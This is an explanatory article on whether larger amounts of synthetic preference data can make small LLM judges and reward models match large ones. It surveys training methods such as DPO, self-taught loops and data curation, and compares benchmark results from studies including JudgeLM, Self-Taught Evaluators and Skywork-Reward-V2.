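# Can more synthetic preference data make small LLM judges match large ones?

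## What a judge model is and how its training data is generated

A judge model is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. It receives a question with one or more answers and returns a score or a verdict on which answer is better. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, pick the best of several draft answers, and supply the reward signal for training new models. The best judges are large general-purpose models that are expensive to run, so many groups train smaller ones, largely on examples that programs and other models have generated. They hope that enough of these examples will make a small judge as good as a large one.

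### Why models judge models

Much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. A program can check whether a sum comes to 60, but not whether a travel post about Hawaii is engaging. People can judge that, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using a strong model instead, a practice now usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". The study compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

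GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but that is a lower standard than being correct. On ten maths questions, each tried with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 with the standard prompt accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 3 when it first solved the problem itself and was then shown its solution beside the two answers.

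Human labels are expensive, and they also become outdated. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that the labels describe the answers of older, weaker models, while newer models make different mistakes. Both problems are reasons to generate labels automatically. Small judges are useful mostly because they are faster and cheaper to run. A judge that supplies rewards during training has to read every attempt by the model being trained. Because such uses require quick verdicts, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose starting models that write little or no reasoning in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*.

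### Generative judges and reward models

A generative judge writes text, usually some reasoning followed by a verdict such as "A is better". A reward model outputs a single number for each answer instead of text. To build one, developers take a language model and replace the layers that produce the next word with a layer that outputs this number, as *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes.

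A reward model always scores one answer at a time. Some generative judges also score a single answer ("pointwise" judging), while others compare two answers side by side ("pairwise" judging). The two methods do not always agree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that an answer that scored 5 can lose a direct comparison to one that scored 4.

Both kinds of judge learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label that marks one of them as better. To turn such labels into numbers, reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

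P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2 and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts an 88% chance that A is the preferred answer. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)). In the example, this penalty is 0.13 if A is labelled better and 2.13 if B is. A wrong label on a pair the model already ranks correctly therefore pushes the model strongly towards the wrong ranking, which is one reason label quality matters as well as quantity.

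A reward model can score a wrong answer almost the same as a correct one, or even higher. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which explained the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. Under the formula, the correct answer has a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short wrong answer and a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the long one.

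### Preference pairs without people

In synthetic preference data, a program or a model produces the answers, the labels or both. The labeller, which decides which of two answers counts as better, is the main thing to know about any such dataset.

The most direct substitute for a human rater is a larger model. For example, a large model is given the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue" and two answers, one about light bouncing around in the air and one that opens with the term Rayleigh scattering. It picks the first, and its choice becomes the label. A model whose verdicts or reasoning another model learns to imitate is called a teacher model. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe a group of judges trained on human preferences or on GPT-4's verdicts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats one "gold-standard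 judge" as the truth, both for training smaller judges and for grading them. A teacher can label answers on any topic, but its labels include its mistakes because nothing in the procedure checks for them.

Wang and colleagues label preference pairs without needing a verdict on which answer is better. They have a model answer a user's instruction, then write a slightly different instruction and answer that one. The second answer is labeled as the worse response to the original instruction. For example, if the user wants a packing list for a week in Oslo in January, the model might change January to July and write a good list full of T-shirts, which is a poor answer to the original request. But nothing has compared the two answers, so some of those labeled worse are presumably fine. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object to using forced errors of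 this kind in tests because they don't look like the errors models make by themselves. The objection seems to apply to training data too, since a judge could learn to spot signs that an error was forced.

When answers have a rigid format, an ordinary program can insert the error. Xu and colleagues do this with the commands a model sends to outside software. A correct command might be book_table(guests=4, time="19:30"). The program replaces the 4 with the word "four", or adds an argument the function does not accept, and the broken command becomes the worse answer. These labels are nearly certain to be correct and cost almost nothing. The method is little use for packing lists, which have no syntax to break.

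For maths, code and exam questions, a known solution can be used to label answers as right or wrong. For example, a model might be asked 20 times for the average speed of a train that covers 150 km in two and a half hours. If 14 answers give the correct speed of 60 km/h and six do not, pairing each correct answer with each wrong one yields up to 84 preference pairs. Xu and colleagues sample up to 20 answers per question, from 12 models in six families, so that the judge sees many styles of answer. The wrong answers contain natural errors. However, the check typically covers only the final result, so it accepts correct results reached through bad reasoning. Tan and colleagues also found that automatic checkers rejected some correct solutions because of trivial formatting differences, and the researchers dropped every answer on which a second model disagreed with the checker.

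Developers can also filter existing preference data instead of generating more. Thousands of them share such data online, much of it labeled by models of uneven quality. An old data set might rank an answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital above one that names Canberra. If a reward model scores the Canberra answer higher, its score contradicts the ranking, and the filter removes the pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used an elaborate version of this filter to cut 40 million pairs to 26 million. Humans contributed indirectly, by verifying the examples that guided the filter. Selecting, filtering or correcting pairs before training is called curation.

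Training sets often mix these methods. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained its judges on 22,000 pairs, 17,000 made by altering instructions and 5,000 by grading maths answers against known solutions.

### Three ways to train a generative judge

A reward model can be trained on labels alone, but a generative judge must also learn to write its reasoning, which labels do not contain.

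Imitation is the simplest remedy. For each preference pair, Wang and colleagues sample 15 verdicts with reasoning from the current model, discard those that contradict the label, and train the model to reproduce one of the rest. Then they repeat the cycle with the improved model. The text to imitate can come from a teacher model instead, but Xu and colleagues advise against it because a teacher's reasoning differs from what the small model would write, and results depend heavily on the choice of teacher. However, a judge that learns from its own correct verdicts gets no direct training on the pairs it always fails, because a pair is dropped if none of its samples is correct.

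Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes use of the failures. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to train chatbots. It takes two texts, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second, with the most force where the model has them the wrong way round. The mathematics is Bradley-Terry again, with the score of a text y defined as

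r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the text, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how closely the new model must stay to that copy. When the model in training is a judge, the two texts are verdicts on the same pair of answers. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) samples eight verdicts per question and sets correct ones against incorrect ones. In *FairJudge* (2026) the preferred verdict comes from a stronger teacher and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one.

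In reinforcement learning, the judge writes a verdict, receives a reward and is adjusted to produce more of what was rewarded. Whitehouse and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the label and 0 for any other, and compare each attempt with a group of attempts at the same question. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to train judges, but criticises it for applying the reward equally to every word of the reasoning, including words that had nothing to do with the result. A judge that guesses also gets the reward half the time. This falls to a quarter under a stricter rule from Whitehouse and colleagues, which rewards the judge only if it is right with the answers in both orders.

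### The tests and where their labels come from

Most of the numbers in this debate come from six tests. Some are based on human opinion, some on solutions that a program can check, and some on both.

- MT-Bench human agreement, from Zheng and colleagues, measures how often a judge sides with human raters on their 80 questions. The labels come from people, about 3,000 votes in all.
- RewardBench has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. People verified the labels, although many of the reasoning items set working code against buggy code, which a program could also check.
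- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also titled *RewardBench 2*, is harder. In five of its six subjects the judge must find one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The labels are mixed: programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, people verified the maths items, and the factuality labels are those on which two language models agreed. Both versions are still in use, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).
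- JudgeBench consists of 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. All the labels come from checkable solutions, and GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, so style gives little away.
- RM-Bench looks for subtle errors and for weakness towards style. It presents each answer in a short, a long and a formatted version, and its hardest setting puts a plain correct answer against a wrong one with better presentation. Unit tests or known answers settle the code and maths labels; people checked the chat labels.
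- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), from Frick and colleagues, has two halves. One holds 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. The other takes its labels from five benchmarks with checkable answers.

The source of the labels affects what a high score means. When people supply the labels, their disagreement limits how high any judge can score. Lambert and colleagues cite ceilings of 60 to 70% for older collections of human preferences. Two judges with equal scores near such a ceiling may still perform quite differently on questions that have a right answer.

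### Consistent accuracy

Many judges are sensitive to the order of the two answers they compare. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of very similar answers. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 24%, mostly because Claude-v1 favoured the first answer. JudgeBench therefore shows every pair in both orders. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge gets right both times.

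Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of answers, each shown in both orders. It is right in both orders on five pairs and wrong in both on one. On each of the other four, it picks the first answer both times, so it is right once and wrong once. It gets 14 of 20 verdicts right, so its ordinary accuracy is 70%, but its consistent accuracy is 50%. A judge that always picked the first answer would have an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a consistent accuracy of zero.

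Random guessing scores 25% on this measure, because a judge has to pick the right answer in both orders, and Xu and colleagues use that figure as the chance level. Tan and colleagues instead put chance at 50% and describe GPT-4o, which scored 51% with a plain prompt, as no better than guessing. That baseline is too high for a judge that guesses independently each time. It does fit reward models, which score each answer separately, so their preference doesn't depend on the order. If a generative judge and a reward model both score 55% on JudgeBench, the judge is therefore 30 points above chance and the reward model is 5 points above.

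### The question, stated precisely

A weak judge is simply one that is less accurate than another on a stated test, and it is usually smaller and cheaper. Whether synthetic data lets it match a strong judge depends on which two judges one compares, on which test, and with data from which labeller. A convenient measure is the share of the gap closed:

(trained judge's score − base model's score) ÷ (strong judge's score − base model's score)

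The base model is the model from which the judge's training started. Results from Whitehouse and colleagues show how much the measured benefit of training depends on the benchmark and the strong judge used for comparison. Their small judge started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It was trained on 22,000 pairs, with labels derived from altered instructions and known solutions. Training raised its RewardBench score from 69.5 to 85.7, closing 77% of the gap to DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that scored 90.6. On JudgeBench, its score rose from 32.3 to 42.0, closing 27% of the gap to DeepSeek-R1's 68.9. The trained small judge slightly outscored Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without judge training, which scored 85.4 on RewardBench.

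There are three views on whether more synthetic preference data can make small judges match large ones. The first is that small judges mainly lack examples, so more synthetic data will close the gap. The second is that adding more data does little by itself, and that selecting the pairs carefully matters more. The third is that the small model's own ability sets a limit that more preference data cannot raise.

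## The view that more synthetic data closes the gap

Supporters of this view think small judges mainly lack examples. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) say many earlier judges were narrow because their training sets were small. These judges learned from fewer than 100,000 samples and could only compare two answers by one fixed set of criteria. They did badly when the task changed, for example when ties were allowed.

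People could supply the missing examples, but this is slow and expensive. Expert panels built the test for the Russian-language evaluation project in *Eye of Judgement* (2025), and making a training set of the same size by hand would have taken as much time and labour again. Reusing the same experts risked leaking test material into the training data, and hiring new ones would have doubled the project's cost. The researchers instead generated the training set, with answers from 15 open models.

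Synthetic preference pairs cost far less than human-labelled ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) estimates that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30, while a pair written and labelled by models costs one to two cents. So $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or, at the lower price, about 98,000 synthetic ones. Training sets of that size are no longer unusual. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used 100,000 data points labelled by its gold-standard judge.

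If a small judge's accuracy keeps rising with the number of synthetic preference pairs used to train it, a developer can improve the judge by generating more pairs. The number needed depends on how steeply accuracy rises, which an early study measured directly.

### From 3,500 labels to 100,000

For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 questions from public instruction sets and gathered answers from 11 open models. For each question, they drew two answers at random and had GPT-4 score both and explain the scores. They trained Vicuna chatbots with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to produce the same scores and explanations. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie.

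The researchers repeated the training with four amounts of data. The table shows the percentage of about 5,000 held-out questions on which each judge agreed with GPT-4.

| Judge | 3,500 examples | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.9 | 78.9 | 81.4 | 83.7 |
| 13B | 80.6 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| 33B | 85.4 | 87.5 | 88.8 | 90.1 |

More data helped every model at every step, and it helped the smallest model most. The 7B judge gained 7.8 points in all and the 33B judge gained 4.7, so the gap between them shrank from 9.5 points to 6.4. The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers. The 7B judge gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 73% of cases with the smallest training set and in 83% with the largest. This is good evidence for the view, because only the amount of data changes along each row.

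However, the 7B judge with 100,000 examples still scored lower than the 33B judge with 3,500. Each step in the table roughly triples the data, and the 7B judge gained 3.0, then 2.5, then 2.3 points. If it kept gaining 2.3 points per step, it would need about 240,000 examples to match the 33B judge's worst score and nearly three million to match its best. Those estimates are probably too low, since the gains were shrinking. Three million is still a plausible number of synthetic examples, given that Liu and colleagues trained *Skywork-Reward-V2* on 26 million pairs. Zhu and colleagues stopped at 100,000 because labelling had already cost about $4,000.

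A more serious problem is that these scores measure agreement with GPT-4, which also wrote the training labels. A judge that learned to repeat GPT-4's mistakes would score higher for it. Zhu and colleagues also tested their finished judges on a separate set with human labels. The 7B judge agreed with people 65.1% of the time, the 13B judge 69.0%, the 33B judge 75.2% and GPT-4 66.5%. This is encouraging for small judges, since even the 7B model came within 1.4 points of GPT-4. But all three judges were trained on the full training set, so the comparison doesn't show how agreement with people changes as data grows.

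Some of the early improvement may also come from learning the output format rather than from better judgement. Before training, the 13B Vicuna model failed on 77% of the questions because it could not produce a pair of scores. A few thousand examples are presumably enough to teach the format, so performance would rise steeply at first.

Reference answers also improved the 7B judge. When it was given them in both training and testing, it reached 80.2% agreement with 3,500 training examples, a level that took between 10,000 and 30,000 examples without references.

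Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that gains diminish sooner. In *Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation*, they trained tiny evaluators, with 125 and 355 million parameters, on 5,000 to 25,000 star ratings from ChatGPT. Most of the benefit came early, and they settled on 15,000 ratings because more were not worth the cost. New source texts helped slightly more than extra outputs for texts already in the set. Human labels produced better evaluators than similar numbers of ChatGPT labels, so the case for synthetic labels depends on having many more of them.

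Banerjee and colleagues saw an even earlier plateau, though they were training models to write answers, not judge them. On summarisation, most of the improvement came within the first $100 of synthetic data, or about 5,000 pairs. On general helpfulness, it came within a few hundred dollars, and one of their three models got worse when they raised the budget to $1,000. Human data did almost nothing at small budgets but kept helping as they added more. With 10,000 human pairs, which cost $13,000, two of the three models beat their best synthetic results on helpfulness.

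Banerjee and colleagues suspect that their synthetic data was too uniform. A single 8B model wrote every example and a single judge labelled them all, so later examples may have added little new information. JudgeLM's answers came from 11 models, which might be why its curve was still rising at 100,000 examples.

### Training a judge on its own verdicts

JudgeLM needed GPT-4 for every label. Wang and colleagues did without a stronger labeller in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), and their judge still beat GPT-4 on RewardBench. They started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

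1. They took instructions that real users had typed into ChatGPT and had another open model, Mixtral, sort them by topic. They kept the 20,582 that Mixtral classed as reasoning, expecting these to be hard.
2. Mixtral answered each instruction and then an altered version of it, which supplied the worse answer, as with the January and July packing lists.
3. A judge saw the two answers in random order and wrote 15 verdicts with reasoning. The researchers kept one correct verdict per pair, chosen at random.
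4. They balanced the set so that the first and the second answer won equally often, and trained Llama to reproduce the verdicts they had kept.
5. The newly trained judge then wrote the verdicts for the next round. Each round started again from the original Llama model, not from the latest judge.

Mixtral generated the verdicts for the first round because no trained judge existed yet. Training restarts every round, so a later judge differs from an earlier one because it learned from a better judge's verdicts, not simply because it had more training.

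These are the RewardBench scores after each round, with other judges for comparison:

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
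| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Same model, human labels (HelpSteer2), one round | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 83.7 | 98.0 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The final judge, trained on synthetic data, scored 4 points higher overall than GPT-4 and 4.6 higher than Llama-3.1-405B, a model almost six times its size. It also beat a judge with the same Llama base model that was trained on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations.

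Nearly all of the improvement came from two categories, Chat Hard and Safety. Reasoning rose by only 2.5 points, which closes 30% of the gap to GPT-4, even though every training instruction came from the reasoning category. One round of training on human labels raised the same score by 8.2 points. Chat Hard may have improved partly because its test examples resemble the training data. Many of the wrong answers in that category are good answers to a slightly different request, and the altered-instruction method produces the same kind of wrong answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues make a similar point about EvalBiasBench, a test of judges' biases whose creators built its examples in much the same way.

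The synthetic judge's lead over the judge trained on human labels (HelpSteer2) also depends on how many rounds of training each gets. After one round each, the human-label judge was ahead, 85.6 to 83.9. When Wang and colleagues gave it repeated rounds too, it reached 87.0, which cut the synthetic judge's final lead from 2.7 points to 1.3. A reward model that Nvidia built from the same Llama model and the same human data scored 88.8, slightly higher than either judge.

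On MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes, Llama agreed with people 77.8% of the time before training, only 1.3 points less than GPT-4 (79.1%). The trained judge scored 79.0% after the first round, dipped to 77.5% in a later round, and scored 78.9% after the fifth. The last four rounds added 4.4 points on RewardBench but brought no improvement on MT-Bench. Disagreement among the human raters may hide small improvements on this test.

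Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their method only on 70B models, not smaller ones. The method also needs a starting model that can already judge reasonably well, because the judge can't learn from a pair it never gets right. Their result is therefore evidence that a large open model can catch up with larger ones, but not that an 8B model could do the same.

### More rounds are not the same as more data

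All five rounds drew on the same 20,582 instructions, so they are a poor measure of how accuracy changes with more data. Two things could change between rounds. The judge might find a correct verdict for more of the pairs, so that fewer drop out and the amount of data grows. The reasoning in those verdicts might also improve, which would not change the amount of data.

Suppose the first judge produces a correct verdict for 14,000 pairs and a later one for 18,000. The training set has grown by 29%, but it can never exceed the pool of pairs, and the 4,000 new examples are pairs that the earlier judge failed to judge correctly. Wang and colleagues expected this growth, but their scores do not separate its effect from that of better reasoning. Measuring the effect of quantity would require keeping the judge that writes the verdicts fixed and training on 5,000, then 10,000, then 20,000 instructions.

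Other experiments in the same study suggest that the kind of pair matters a lot. When the researchers trained on synthetic pairs about maths, coding or safety instead of reasoning, the overall score after one round was between 79.3 and 79.6, compared with 83.5 for reasoning. When they kept the reasoning instructions but asked the model for a bad answer without first altering the instruction, the score was 80.7. Each of these changes lowered the score by about as much as the later rounds raised it. Mixing in human-labelled pairs had no clear effect. Seven mixtures, from all synthetic to all human, scored between 83.3 and 85.8, and the score did not rise steadily with the share of either kind.

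### The same loop on an 11B model

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a similar loop on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a much smaller model that reads images as well as text. They used 100,000 prompts with images, and the model generated all of its own pairs.

For captions and other long answers, the model described an image and then changed one or two details. In one example, a skyline of glass towers with 40 to 50 storeys became a suburb of brick buildings with 10 to 15. The unaltered text counted as the better answer. This method doesn't suit short answers, because a random wrong choice is often too easy to spot, so the model answered each of those questions 16 times. If at least five answers agreed, the most common answer became the better one, and a different answer, drawn at random, became the worse one.

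The judge then assessed every pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only pairs that it got right both times. They continued training from the previous judge, whereas Wang and colleagues started over. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two tests after four rounds. The last column shows the share of the gap to Llama-3.2-90B that the training closed. That model is from the same family and has eight times the parameters.

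| Test and category | 11B before | 11B after | 90B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VL-RewardBench** | 38.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 | 99% |
| General instructions | 29.7 | 50.3 | 42.6 | 160% |
| Hallucination | 30.4 | 51.4 | 57.3 | 78% |
| Reasoning | 54.9 | 59.6 | 61.7 | 69% |
| **Multimodal RewardBench** | 49.9 | 53.9 | 61.8 | 34% |
| General | 59.0 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 2% |
| Knowledge | 50.6 | 55.6 | 61.2 | 47% |
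| Reasoning | 51.7 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 47% |
| Safety | 31.7 | 32.9 | 51.9 | 6% |
| Questions about images | 56.5 | 68.9 | 77.1 | 60% |

On the first test, the small judge caught up with the 90B model and slightly passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 53.6. The paper's abstract gives the small judge's final score as 51, which would close about 81% of the gap. On the second test, it closed only a third of the gap to the 90B model and a fifth of the gap to GPT-4o, which scored 71.3.

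Lin and colleagues trace some of the weak results to missing kinds of data. They never asked the model for toxic or biased answers, so the judge had no safety examples to learn from. Accuracy in the "General" category was flat overall, but it rose from 54 to 64 on one source of images and fell from 58 to 52 on another, which has more varied pictures than the training set. More pairs of the same kind would probably not have fixed either problem. Several starting scores are also below 50, the accuracy expected from random guessing on a single choice between two answers. The untrained model probably made a systematic error, such as favouring the answer in one position, and part of the improvement may come from correcting that.

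In this study, the judge got 19% of pairs right in both orders at the start and 43% by the fourth round, so the usable training data more than doubled. But the judge's reasoning also seems to have improved. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the later reasoning was better in 55% of cases and the earlier in 10%.

Lin and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to isolating quantity. For questions with short answers, they compared pairs built by majority vote with pairs built from the known correct answers. The judge trained on majority-vote pairs did better, by an average of 8.6% on reasoning and 9.5% on questions about images, even though the majority is sometimes wrong. One reason was that more of the majority-vote pairs survived the filter. When the researchers cut that set to the size of the other, its advantage shrank but did not disappear, so something besides quantity also contributed.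 They suspect that a correct label does not guarantee sound reasoning. In one case the judge picked the right transcription of a number because it came with more description, and missed the extra digit in the wrong one.

They also tried a looser rule that required only three matching answers out of 16 for a majority. This produced more training data and a judge of about the same quality.

### 680,000 samples

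Wang, Xu and colleagues wanted a large and varied training set, so they trained judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on 680,000 samples covering three kinds of evaluation: comparing two answers, rating one answer from 1 to 5, and deciding whether an answer meets a requirement.

Each DPO sample pairs a preferred text with a rejected one, and most of these texts are evaluations. A teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, evaluated each example 20 times. Evaluations that agreed with the known label became preferred texts, and the others became rejected ones. In 70% of the samples, the judge learns from reasoning plus a verdict. Another 15% contain only the verdict, because in a long explanation the few words that determine the verdict get little weight. In the last 15%, the judge reads an evaluation and reconstructs the answers it describes.

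The reasoning is synthetic, but many of the labels are human. The samples come from 22 datasets, of which 17 have human annotations and five have synthetic ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence for synthetic labels than a reader might infer from the figure of 680,000.

| Average over | 8B before | 8B judge | 70B judge | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, 7 tests (% correct) | 71.3 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 76.8 |
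| Ratings, 4 tests (correlation) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Requirements, 2 tests (% correct) | 82.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 85.5 |

The 8B judge beat GPT-4o at comparing answers, matched it on checking requirements and closed 65% of the gap on ratings. Some of its lead in comparisons comes from PreferenceBench, which closely resembles part of the training data. On that test the 8B judge scored 94.4 and GPT-4o scored 78.6. Without it, the averages are 78.7 and 76.5, so the 8B judge still leads, but by about half as much. The 70B judge, trained on the same data, was better than the 8B judge at all three tasks.

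Wang, Xu and colleagues varied how the 8B model learned from its data, but their main experiments did not vary the amount. Training the model only to imitate good evaluations raised its average on comparisons from 71.3 to 73.2. Training it on good and bad evaluations together, with all three kinds of sample, raised the average to 80.9. Most of the benefit of a very large dataset on this task therefore depended on the training method. On ratings, however, imitation alone raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.66, most of the way to the final 0.68.

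Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that data volume isn't decisive. A later version of their self-taught 70B judge averaged 82.3 on the seven comparison tests, two points less than the 70B judge here, and their published recipe used only about 20,000 instructions. The two judges differ in too many ways for this to test the effect of data size, but we would expect a larger difference if volume were decisive.

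The study's best evidence that more data helps comes from a task the judges had not specialised in. The researchers trained both the finished 8B judge and the ordinary Llama model it had started from on 12,500 pairs that test whether an answer is faithful to a source document. On a benchmark of such judgements, the 8B judge then scored 55.6% and the Llama model 45.2%. OpenAI's o1, a much stronger general model, scored 55.3%. The earlier training on 680,000 samples therefore added about ten points on a new kind of question, although its breadth may have mattered as much as its size. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, by Xu and colleagues, continues in this direction with a still larger training set and a wider range of tasks.

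## The view that selection matters more than volume

Supporters of this view agree that a small judge can match a large one, but they think whether it does depends mainly on which preference pairs it learns from. Public preference data contains many wrong labels and many pairs with no real difference between the answers. In their work on *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues found vague questions to which both answers asked for clarification in different words. A judge learns little about quality from such pairs, even if it trains on a million of them.

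Early evidence came from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), in which the same team trained reward models on three sets of public data and compared the models' RewardBench scores.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 from a widely used public mixture | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| 378,000 from seven other sources | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 80,000 selected from the 378,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

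Most of the 378,000 pairs were written entirely by models. The team ranked them by the scores another reward model had given the answers, then kept the top 30% in maths and coding and the top 10% in other subjects. The resulting set produced the best judges, though it was only about a ninth the size of the largest set. However, most of the improvement came from switching to better sources. Narrowing the 378,000 pairs to 80,000 added only 0.7 points for the 8B model and 1.2 for the 27B model.

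### How Skywork-Reward-V2 selects its pairs

In the 2025 project, Liu and colleagues applied selection to a much larger pool. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, kept 26 million, and used those to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage covers about a million pairs and starts from a cleaned version of the earlier 80,000. Language models write notes on each pair, such as whether the question has an objective answer and what the user probably wants. People then decide which answer is better. They may use search engines, ask chatbots and have code run, but the final decision has to be their own. These human-verified pairs form a "gold" set, which guides the rest of the process through eight rounds:

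1. The researchers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, and test it on the gold set.
2. They look for gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and search the unverified pool for similar ones. A wrong verdict brings in eight similar pairs. If the reward model gives the right answer a probability p, the number is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 60% brings in four pairs and one of 90% brings in a single pair.
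3. A group of large language models judges each new pair, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as worked examples. Each model judges several times, and their combined vote becomes the label.

The second stage filters the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. It uses two reward models: the best one from the first stage, and one trained only on gold pairs. Pairs whose existing labels agree with the first model are not relabelled. The large language models judge the rest, again with gold examples in the prompt. A pair stays in the data only if its label agrees with the gold-trained model and with either the other reward model or the language models.

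In samples of the filtered data, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and with 92% of their decisions to reverse a label. When two of the team's 2024 reward models did the filtering instead, the figures were 71% and 60%. The quality of the filter therefore depends heavily on the human-verified pairs behind it.

Fewer than 20 people did the labelling over about nine months. At their usual pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, they would have labelled roughly 100,000, or 0.4% of the final 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues give only an upper limit of 500,000.

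### Small reward models against a 70B one

The table compares three of the new reward models with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open reward model. One of the tests in the table, RMB, covers 49 kinds of everyday request and takes its labels from GPT-4's ratings, with human checks.

| Test | Earlier 70B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
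| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| PPE, human votes | 64.2 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 64.4 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 78.1 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 80.0 |
| **Average** | 73.8 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 85.8 |

The 1.7B model averaged 75.2, compared with 73.8 for the 70B model, and scored higher on five of the seven tests. On RewardBench 2, it was 8.2 points behind. About three quarters of that gap comes from one category, which tests whether a judge treats several correct answers as equally good. The 1.7B model scored 48.7 in that category, and the 70B model scored 86.2.

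The team also compared the judges' verdicts with human ones on a private test set. The 1.7B model agreed with people 71.0% of the time, slightly less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (72.1%) and GPT-4o (74.3%). The Llama-3.1-8B version reached 81.2%, so the case for small judges is much stronger at 8B than at 1.7B.

Size still matters. The 70B model learned from older data, and Liu and colleagues trained nothing larger than 8B on theirs because of the cost. They note that larger base models usually gain more. Among their Qwen3 models, the average score rises with size, from 70.9 at 0.6B to 75.2 at 1.7B, 77.8 at 4B and 79.3 at 8B. Better data outweighed a large difference in size, but a 70B model trained on the same data might well have beaten the 8B model.

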